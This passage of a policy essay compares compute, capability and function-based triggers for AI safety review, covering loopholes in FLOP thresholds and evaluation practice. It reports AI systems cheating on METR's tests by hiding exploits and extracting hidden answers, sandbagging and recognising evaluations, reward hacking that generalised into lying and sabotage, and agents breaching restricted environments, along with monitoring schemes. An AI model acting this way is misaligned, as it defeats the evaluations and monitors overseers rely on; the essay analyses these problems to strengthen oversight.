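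An outside company with a copy of Model M's weights has the most to gain from splitting. It could do the whole 3×10^25 in one run and become a provider with systemic-risk duties, or do it in three and have a fair argument that it had not become one. If it didn't know how much compute went into Model M, the fallback figure would apply, and each of the three parts would be about three times the limit. A company that plans to split its work therefore has a good reason to find out, or at least estimate, how much compute Model M used.

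The last row misses the run altogether, which is a little uncomfortable for supporters. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute because they think the scaling laws describe pretraining, developers fine-tune models too often for anyone to keep recounting, and fine-tuning is too small to matter much. In the examples available to them in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14%. Model M's RL run takes 37.5%. They do want developers to evaluate improved versions periodically, and whenever a version amounts to a new model family. Their scheme might therefore still cover Model M, but only if the model's pretraining alone had already passed the threshold.

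#### Where the numbers are soft

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on how much compute a run used. Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on hardware differed from those based on the model's size and data by an average factor of about 1.4. If one method put Model M's total at 1.1×10^26, the other could put it at about 7.9×10^25, well below California's threshold. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which stops a developer from choosing the lower one.

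The EU's guidelines accept any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An outside company that used 3×10^25 FLOP on Model M could therefore report about 2.3×10^25 in good faith. The reported figure is 29% of Model M's original compute, so the one-third rule wouldn't apply. This margin matters a great deal for a model designed to finish near a threshold, though it makes little difference for models that are ten times over one.

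The word "market" also makes the Act's coverage depend on how a model is described. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. If Model M is already on sale in the EU, its RL version is part of the same model's life and the provider's duties continue. If nobody outside the company has ever used Model M, whether the duties apply may depend on whether the company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service". If staff use the model to write the company's software, one could argue either way. Counting FLOP replaces the label "frontier" with a number, but it doesn't settle whether a model counts as internal.

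### Four loopholes

Splitting a run leaves the total compute unchanged. Pistillo and Villalobos focus more on four techniques that let a developer reach the same capability with less countable compute. Some of their legal advice is out of date because they wrote when Executive Order 14110 was still in force, but the techniques still exist.

#### Fine-tuning

A developer could train a model to just below a threshold and then fine-tune it on general data, so that neither run exceeds the threshold alone. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The aggregate test covers fine-tuning that is split into smaller runs. Each part of Model M's RL is below 15%, but the parts add up to 37.5%, so all of the RL would count and the total would pass 10^26.

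They leave out smaller amounts for practical reasons. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, and at the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. They also want developers to be able to fine-tune a model for alignment without adding to the compute that regulators count.

The 15% figure is less exact than it looks. It is derived from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and training data. Losses in that study varied by about 1%, so a 2% improvement was chosen as the smallest that one could confidently distinguish from noise. Under the version of the scaling law used for the calculation, a 2% lower loss needs 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which was rounded up to 15%.

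The 15% line is an estimate of how much extra ordinary training produces a detectable change in loss. It doesn't measure what RL or a well-chosen fine-tune can do. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute, and their rule would not count that training. The line is a sensible way to leave out trivial jobs, but I wouldn't assume that nothing important happens below it.

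#### Model reuse

Developers can also use an existing model to train another with less compute, as in distillation. Kickstarting is similar, but the new model may go on to surpass the existing one. "Reincarnation" methods in reinforcement learning start from previously trained agents instead of from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such methods can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten.

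The savings from reusing an earlier model are often smaller than the maximum reported. One kickstarting experiment matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and work on reincarnation found savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. For distilled language models, the figures mix savings in compute with reductions in size, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as good as its teacher. In the one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times.

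They suggest that a regulator could either apply the rules to a student whenever its teacher was above the threshold, or divide the threshold by ten for models made this way, which would give 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The first seems better to me because it requires only a record of which model taught which, not an estimate of how much compute was saved. It would also catch what they call an "incognito" teacher, a large model that the developer never releases and uses only to train a smaller one for sale. But the EU's guidelines have since excluded the teacher's training compute from the student's total.

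#### Model expansion

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos give compute savings of 20% to 76%, and suggest lowering the threshold for such models to half its normal value, or to a fifth to be cautious.

The range comes from small models. The 76% saving was for DeiT-B, an image classifier, and the same study found savings of 39% and 60% for two small language models. These percentages may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. The EU's guidelines address part of the problem by counting the compute used to train any weights a developer reuses as a starting point. Even with that compute included, the expanded model may be more capable than its total suggests, because expansion saves compute.

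#### Inference compute

The last technique shifts compute from training to inference, when the model responds to requests. A developer can let a model produce more text before it answers, or have it try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, they think 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could replace a 1,000 to 10,000 times increase in training compute.

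So a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with enough compute for each request, perform like one trained with 10^26. They propose adding the equivalent amount to the training total. (Their own worked example slips here: it raises compute per request from 10^11 to 10^15 and calls this three orders of magnitude, when it is four.)

The amount of training that extra attempts can replace varies with the task. In the experiments Pistillo and Villalobos use, trying ten times as many solutions to mathematics problems was worth about five times more training. This approach suits problems where a program can recognise the right answer. They point out that it is also expensive, because the developer pays again for every request. That should discourage a company with millions of customers, but it's less of an obstacle for Model M, which only the developer's staff will use and whose engineering work might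 be valuable enough to cover the cost.

If inference counted toward a model's compute total, the total would no longer depend only on training. A developer can change the amount of inference from one day to the next, long after training has ended, so a regulator would have to ask how the company runs the model. That is a reasonable question, but the regulator couldn't know the total in advance.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that all their estimated reductions in compute come from experiments that were not designed to measure them. They show fairly convincingly that capability does not always rise and fall with training compute, but their specific multipliers are too uncertain to write into a law.

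#### Combining models

Developers can also combine separate models without further training. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes an experiment in which six open models were given each other's answers and together outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark. Each had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Fenwick found it unclear how existing thresholds would treat the combination.

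The example is less alarming than it sounds. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 at the end of 2024, so GPT-4o was presumably below that threshold too. Success on one chatbot benchmark is also weak evidence of dangerous capabilities. But the example still raises the question of how to count the group's compute, because no single model in it has used the compute of all six.

### Whether compute still predicts capability

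The loopholes matter more if developers already use them in the ordinary course of improving models. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too unstable for thresholds to work. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she objected that many techniques greatly improve performance without adding to training FLOP. She also thought that fixed thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, though *The Limits of Thresholds*, its primer for policymakers, accepts that compute is externally verifiable and often available early in development.

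Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what compute thresholds are supposed to do. They agreed with her that compute is a crude proxy but disagreed about how fast it would get worse, expecting the change to be gradual.

Evidence since then has favored Hooker's view. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released some months earlier, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. If that's right, a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have looked first at the older and generally weaker model.

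Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devoted about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 to post-training, a share they say they wouldn't have predicted a year earlier. They also report that strong results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, once required a model with about 34 billion parameters, but specialised fine-tuning that used about 2% of the original compute raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%. They add that such small models still seem to lack the broader reasoning of large ones, so some minimum amount of pretraining is probably still necessary.

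Hooker's critics can still argue that a threshold doesn't have to rank models correctly. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are both above it, both get a review, and their order hardly matters. The findings become a problem when a capable model falls below the threshold, which is more likely when the threshold is high.

Rewriting the definition of compute to keep up also has drawbacks. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition encourages developers to design systems that comply with it on paper but defeat its purpose. They propose including everything by default, with narrow exceptions. One exception lets a developer leave minor techniques out of its detailed accounts if they make up less than 20% of the total. Model M's RL is 27% of its total, so it would have to be included. But if the developer could treat each of the three smaller runs as a separate minor item, it might leave out two of them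 (18%) and report 9×10^25, so a rule against splitting needs to cover the exceptions as well as the threshold.

Casper and colleagues (2025) addressed the same problem with principles for accounting standards. They wanted standards that leave little room for gaming, that companies in different countries can apply consistently, and that don't discourage developers from reducing risks. The last aim can conflict with the first. Suppose a developer finishes a model at 9.9×10^25 FLOP. Under a fully cumulative count, a large round of safety training could push the model over a 10^26 threshold, so the developer has a small reason to skip that training. If the rule exempts safety training, developers have a reason to call other training "safety", and the regulator again has to judge training by how it is described.

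### The defence of an imprecise filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms but say that critics expect too much of a first step. Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and final its consequences should be. Crossing a compute threshold would lead to notification, evaluation and a risk assessment, and the results would determine the safeguards. A regulator could require a few precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

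Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that training compute can identify which models to evaluate first, though it concedes that compute is an imperfect measure and shouldn't alone decide whether a company may deploy a model. The Institute for Law & AI also treats the threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny.

This answer works well for models that the filter catches unnecessarily, because the developer loses only the time and money spent on evaluations that find little to worry about. It works less well for models that the filter misses, since they never reach the better test. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold helps, but somebody has to know that the model exists and have some reason to suspect it. Those conditions are hard to meet for a model that only its developer's staff use.

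Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, even though supporters could keep it low and rely on the second stage to sort out the models it catches. They think the present threshold catches too many models for regulators to examine properly, and would prefer to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They may well be right about the workload. But at 10^26 FLOP, Model M's original compute would not trigger systemic-risk duties, and whether it acquired them later would depend entirely on somebody adding in the RL compute.

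## The case for testing what the model can do

Regulators count FLOP because the total gives them a rough idea of what a model can do. Supporters of capability-based triggers would rather test the model directly. If a model can break into well-defended computer systems on its own, it is dangerous whether its developer calls it a flagship or a minor update, and whether training took 10^26 FLOP or 10^24.

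A test can also catch models that a compute count misses. A distilled student that has learned its teacher's skill at finding software flaws should show that skill when tested, even if its compute total leaves out the teacher's training. Testing should also catch a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, provided the testers use as much compute on each task as a determined user would. And if a large model can't do anything alarming, it passes the test without its developer having to contest a legal presumption.

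### How a score becomes a decision

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

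In cybersecurity, for example, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, perhaps by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

Nobody can test for that directly without attacking many real critical systems, so OpenAI's automated tests use other tasks as proxies. For each test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, with notes on anything that should affect how the group interprets them. The group can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for an expert deep dive first. The deep dives also help OpenAI check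 that its automated tests measure the right things, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

It helps to set the alert score in advance, because a team that has already seen the result can usually find reasons to raise the threshold a little. But OpenAI still makes the final determination through "holistic judgment". Low scores can be more informative than high ones because, as OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework, some tests can help rule out a level, but passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. For example, a model that fails a basic exam on laboratory methods probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that passes might not be able to either.

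OpenAI sets these levels only for areas that meet five criteria, one of which is that the ability can be tested in a way that closely tracks the potential for harm. That requirement makes sense for a trigger that depends on tests, but it leaves out dangers that nobody can measure well yet. In 2025 OpenAI listed the ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for further research and did not give it its own High or Critical level.

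### When to test again

A capability-based trigger also needs a rule for deciding when a model has changed enough to test again. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to have a fairly precise one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

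- the model had improved on automated tests in risky domains by the equivalent of at least four times the "effective compute"
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated

If neither applied, the policy required no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

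Effective compute combines training operations with improvements in algorithms. A model has four times the effective compute of an earlier one if it improves on the tests as much as the earlier model would have with four times the training compute. A developer could reach that level by doubling the compute and using an algorithm that is twice as efficient. Measuring effective compute answers part of Hooker's complaint about counting raw FLOP. But Anthropic had no comparable measure for fine-tuning and similar improvements, so it used elapsed time for those.

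The rule was once stricter. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the policy's 2024 revision, quotes the original 2023 version, which required tests every three months and after every fourfold jump in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training". In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, after one round of tests finished three days late and the delay improved the results. That is a decent reason, but a developer can do a lot of RL in six months.

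In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped both numbers. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes periodic risk reports, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its staff use, the test is whether risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has analysed before. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish after reaching that conclusion, but the policy sets no separate deadline for reaching it.

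The developer decides what "significantly" means, as it does with "substantial" and "frontier". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. Earlier in February, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

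### How hard to try

Renaming a training run doesn't change the model's test score, but a developer can choose which checkpoint to test. A team might test a model before its last round of RL and then give staff the later version. Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into getting the model to show the most it can do.

When OpenAI tests a model, it tries to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. It uses the strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers may also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

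These choices can matter more than the difference between two models. Suppose that Model M, after its RL run, succeeds at one kind of simulated break-in 20% of the time. If testers allow ten independent attempts and count any success as a pass, the expected score is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The ten-attempt score would trigger an alert set at 50%, but the one-attempt score would not. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't, so the ten-attempt score seems closer to the real danger.

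Anthropic has made roughly this mistake. In its 2024 review of its compliance with its own policy, it admitted that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason in writing before it answers. It still considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team was more candid, saying that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation. That was reassuring in 2024, but it is much less so for models that Anthropic can barely show to be below a threshold.

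### Cheating and the score of GPT-5.6 Sol

After a test, someone still has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

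| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Suppose a regulator had required a review for any model with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR's usual method puts Sol below that line, and the other two put it above. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* compares Sol with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at no less than 16 hours. Depending on the method, Sol could be weaker than Mythos Preview or much stronger. Apart from the cheating, the measurement was also difficult because only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or longer.

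The right way to score an answer the model copied from a hidden file depends on what the trigger is for. If the worry is that a model could do a research engineer's job, it makes sense to fail the answer. If the worry is cyberattacks, a model that finds a way into the hidden file has demonstrated part of the relevant skill, and recording a failure discards useful evidence. A rule should therefore specify the scoring convention for each risk before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the developer can choose the favourable one afterwards and accurately describe it as standard practice.

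METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That judgement may well be right, but an outsider can't reproduce it from the time-horizon test. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

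### When the model recognises the test

The discussion so far has assumed that the model tries to score well. A model might also deliberately score lower than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a problem for a capability-based trigger because a low score exempts a model from further review, and the developer might not know that anything was wrong.

A model can produce misleading results just by recognising a test and behaving differently from how it would in ordinary use. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, tried to make their tests harder to recognise by disguising them as ordinary work. They built more than 1,000 scenarios from settings such as code review and financial trading, and kept words like "test" and "benchmark" out of the prompts. Each scenario had separate checklists for the model's visible answer and its written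 reasoning.

Across 11 openly available reasoning models, the scenarios detected risky behaviour at rates from 14.45% to 72.72%. These rates cover seven kinds of risk, including deception and exploiting badly designed rewards, so they don't show how often models deliberately underperform. Newer generations of models had much lower rates. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the newer models recognise evaluations and adapt to them. Better behaviour would also lower the rates, and the rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

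METR had a similar worry about Sol. It found the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary testing before deployment can't settle whether they have, and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems.

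Developers acknowledge the problem as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as limitations of that argument that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that the models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. OpenAI proposes responding to sandbagging either by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by using a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Using an upper bound is safer than taking a suspicious score at face value, but it only helps if someone suspects the score in the first place.

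### Treating doubt as a yes

Supporters of capability testing have a good general reply to these problems, which is to change what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. It had to identify the likely threats, test for the necessary skills, show that realistic attackers couldn't get useful results, and forecast how much the model might improve before the next full assessment. If it couldn't make the case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold.

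If a developer must show that its model is below the line to avoid extra protections, careless testing leads to more protection, so the developer has an incentive to test well. METR's results for Sol would not have ruled out a time horizon of 16 hours, because even the interval for METR's usual method runs from 5 to 40 hours.

OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it had sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that they had. It took this approach with Astra on 7 August, announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. This mattered because, under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified matching safeguards and security controls. OpenAI confirmed the classification 25 days later. Had it waited for proof, it would have spent those 25 days treating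 Astra as less dangerous than it was.

Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic expected in 2025 that there might be a long period when it couldn't rule out that its models had reached a threshold, even though they weren't demonstrably close to it. If tests keep getting less conclusive, more models will fall into this group, until the trigger applies to almost every strong model. Anthropic moved partway towards this when it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. That may be sensible, but it gives up much of the selectivity that made capability testing attractive.

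People can also disagree about which safeguards a precautionary classification requires, as they did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and such a classification doesn't address models that nobody has tested.

### Testing before training ends

Another objection is that the result of a test comes after at least some of the training it was supposed to govern. By then the developer has spent the money and created weights that somebody could steal. If the model had tools during training, it may already have used them in harmful ways.

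Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would require earlier reviews. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that companies would have to assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Anthropic itself postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January while it strengthened its safeguards, and it didn't need a test score to decide this. But such a law would again have to define which models count as "new" and "frontier".

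The usual answer within the capability approach is to test intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic's original fourfold rule did this, but at wide intervals. If a run finishes at 8×10^25 FLOP and algorithms stay the same, the test before the final one falls at 2×10^25, so three-quarters of the compute comes between the last two tests. The 2025 policy added a check during pretraining for cases where Anthropic lacked the security that an earlier model required. If the new model became as capable as the earlier one, Anthropic would pause training until the security was in place.

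Developers can also leave a margin, so that a test triggers a review before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, but the company later admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish it, and that its techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. This uncertainty matters most for abilities that appear suddenly. If performance improves smoothly, developers can infer a good deal about the end of the run from a test at the halfway point.

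A company can go further and let a forecast trigger the review. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for automated AI research applies when the company observes "or expects" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold each year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9). No test of a single model can measure this directly, because the threshold depends on how fast a company's models are improving.

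In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the filing was about the direction of the company's research, which Anthropic judged to have met the threshold before any particular model had.

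It may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed, however, that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR based its analysis on internal data and staff interviews, and Anthropic redacted much of the published version, so the disagreement is hard for outsiders to settle.

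### Model M after its RL run

The new version of Model M would get the same score under all five descriptions. Suppose the developer fully assessed Model M just before the RL run and found it below every High level. The rules would then differ in when someone has to assess the model again.

| Rule | What would prompt another look |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Three months since the last tests, or a fourfold jump in effective compute |
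| Anthropic, 2025 | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar gains, a fourfold jump, or an order from the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A conclusion that the model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed, or the next periodic report if that conclusion brings it into scope |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A plausible chance that a new or updated deployment reaches another level |

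The run multiplies Model M's raw training compute by only 1.375, so FLOP alone would fall far short of a fourfold increase. Under the 2025 rule, a ten-week RL run could start and finish without requiring a comprehensive assessment, even if it made the model far better at using a terminal, though Anthropic's officer could still order one.

Splitting the training run in three wouldn't do much to help the developer avoid a review under Anthropic's 2025 rule, which compares a model with the last one that received a comprehensive assessment, so small gains add up. OpenAI's wording about updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" doesn't name a baseline, so a team that compared each version only with the one before might find three modest increases, none of them significant.

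The pauses between the parts would also be convenient times to test. If the developer ran its automated cyber tests after every 10^25 FLOP and the model passed the alert level at the second pause, the developer could stop before the last third of the training. By then, though, the model would already have had a terminal and network access for two-thirds of the run.

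## The case for looking at what the run does

Model M's developer knows before the run starts that the model will have a terminal and a network connection, because somebody has to set them up. Function-based triggers rely on facts like these, which are the same whether the developer calls the run an "experiment" or an "update".

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about products on the EU market. The AI Act does not define "agent", and they think a company should worry less about classifying its system's architecture and concentrate on listing the system's external actions, its data flows, the other systems it connects to and the people it affects. A developer could draw up much the same list for a training run.

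### Six facts about a run

Suppose an RL run rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model can earn that reward by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests, and the training will strengthen whichever works. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which cheating by Anthropic's Claude on a coding task generalised into lying and sabotage. Rewarding a model for its written reasoning may also teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts that monitors rely on. A review trigger could cover any run that rewards results in an environment the model can alter, and any run that rewards the reasoning itself.

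Training data can teach a model a dangerous skill directly, for example through working attacks on software. The trigger could include a list of data types that require a review, such as attack code, instructions for weapons, or records of models breaking rules. But data can also change how a model behaves on subjects the data doesn't cover, so a list of topics won't be enough.

Code execution and network access matter because a model that only writes text needs someone else to act on what it writes. Nannini and colleagues call external tool use the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. With a live connection, damage can also spread beyond the developer's own machines. In one hacking exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but meant them to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI reported 19 events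 of concern from the exercise, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. A trigger could apply whenever a model can run code it has written, or can send traffic to any machine outside the job, whether directly or through another service.

The time a model spends working without supervision is a separate issue from the tools it has. If a model had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of overstepping its instructions at each action, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 actions, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, in a post that thezvi quotes, wrote that new risks can emerge as AI systems work over longer periods. A trigger could limit how many minutes or actions a model may work before a person or a monitor checks what it has done.

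How far harm can spread depends on who can use the resulting model and what permissions they can give it. Ten engineers who let it change production code may create more risk than thousands of customers who can only chat with it. For Astra's launch, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and set stricter limits for accounts it judged to be higher risk. A safety review could start whenever a new group of people, or another AI system, gains access to a model. This trigger is close to the label "internal", but it relies on an access list, a technical record that people outside the team can inspect.

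The remaining feature is how the run changes the model's behaviour. The developer can record the other five before the job starts, at least as plans, but can only forecast this one and measure it later. A trigger based on behavioural change therefore works best at a checkpoint or at the end of a run, before anyone gives the model more access.

### OpenAI's August 2026 rule

OpenAI moved some way towards this view after the Hugging Face break-in. It had earlier focused on internal deployments and frontier RL runs because these jobs can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. But other jobs can do the same, and some of them fell outside those categories.

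The rule OpenAI announced on 18 August is triggered by the combination itself. It requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations involving tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". Because Astra may have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required monitoring of all its inference with tools, whatever the purpose.

| Job | Earlier monitoring | Sol-level model under the new rule | Astra |
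|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier RL run with tools | A main focus | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Evaluation with tools | Not guaranteed | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Using tools to produce examples for later training | Not guaranteed | Outside the wording | Mandatory |
| Fine-tuning on stored text, with no tools | Not guaranteed | Outside the wording | Outside the wording |

The rule triggers a safeguard, not a safety review, but the two can be combined. Under OpenAI's procedure, a likely breach of a critical security boundary brings in the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A developer could also use the same condition, tool use combined with capability, to require a review before the job starts.

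Renaming an evaluation as "routine" or "exploratory" does not change whether this rule applies to it. However, the rule still depends on several labels. "RL training" is less clear than it looks, because a student model in distillation may act through the same terminal as it would in an RL run. A team could still truthfully say that nothing rewarded the student for success. The rule's wording is also ambiguous, since "involving tools" could restrict which RL runs are covered as well as which evaluations.

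The phrase "Sol capability" improves on an adjective by making a comparison, but somebody still has to make that comparison, and METR's difficulties in measuring Sol suggest that this will be hard. A model might also be weaker than Sol at most things but better at finding software flaws. OpenAI partly dealt with this by applying its strictest security safeguards to all cyber-related work and anything involving Astra, although teams can still interpret what counts as "cyber-related". A tighter rule would cover any model that matches Sol on at least one test from a published list.

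In October, OpenAI broadened its monitoring and described the result in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, monitoring now covers every RL run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, all internal traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and most work with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This removes the ambiguity about tools for Astra-level models. By November, OpenAI was also monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

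The label "frontier" still affects how closely a run is monitored in this system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that most activity first goes through lightweight detectors, which flag what needs a closer look, while frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to an AI reviewer. A team that avoided the word would therefore get lighter monitoring, though it would no longer escape it altogether.

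### Measuring how far a model has changed

None of the conditions in the August rule concerns behavioural change. The fullest official proposal on behavioural change is *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In it, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues ask when a modified model has changed so much that the AI Act should treat it as a distinct model.

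Their preferred measure compares capability profiles. Testers give both versions of a model the same tasks, graded by difficulty, and estimate each version's level in four domains. A related paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, names the domains:

- attention and scan
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

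The distance between the two versions is the sum of the absolute differences between their levels in each domain, d = Σ|Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|, where Cₒ,ᵢ is the original model's level in domain i and Cₐ,ᵢ is the altered model's. If training raises a model's level by 0.6 in reasoning, 0.2 in conceptualisation and 0.1 in comprehension, and does not change attention, the distance is 0.9. Under a regulator's threshold of 0.8, the altered model would count as new.

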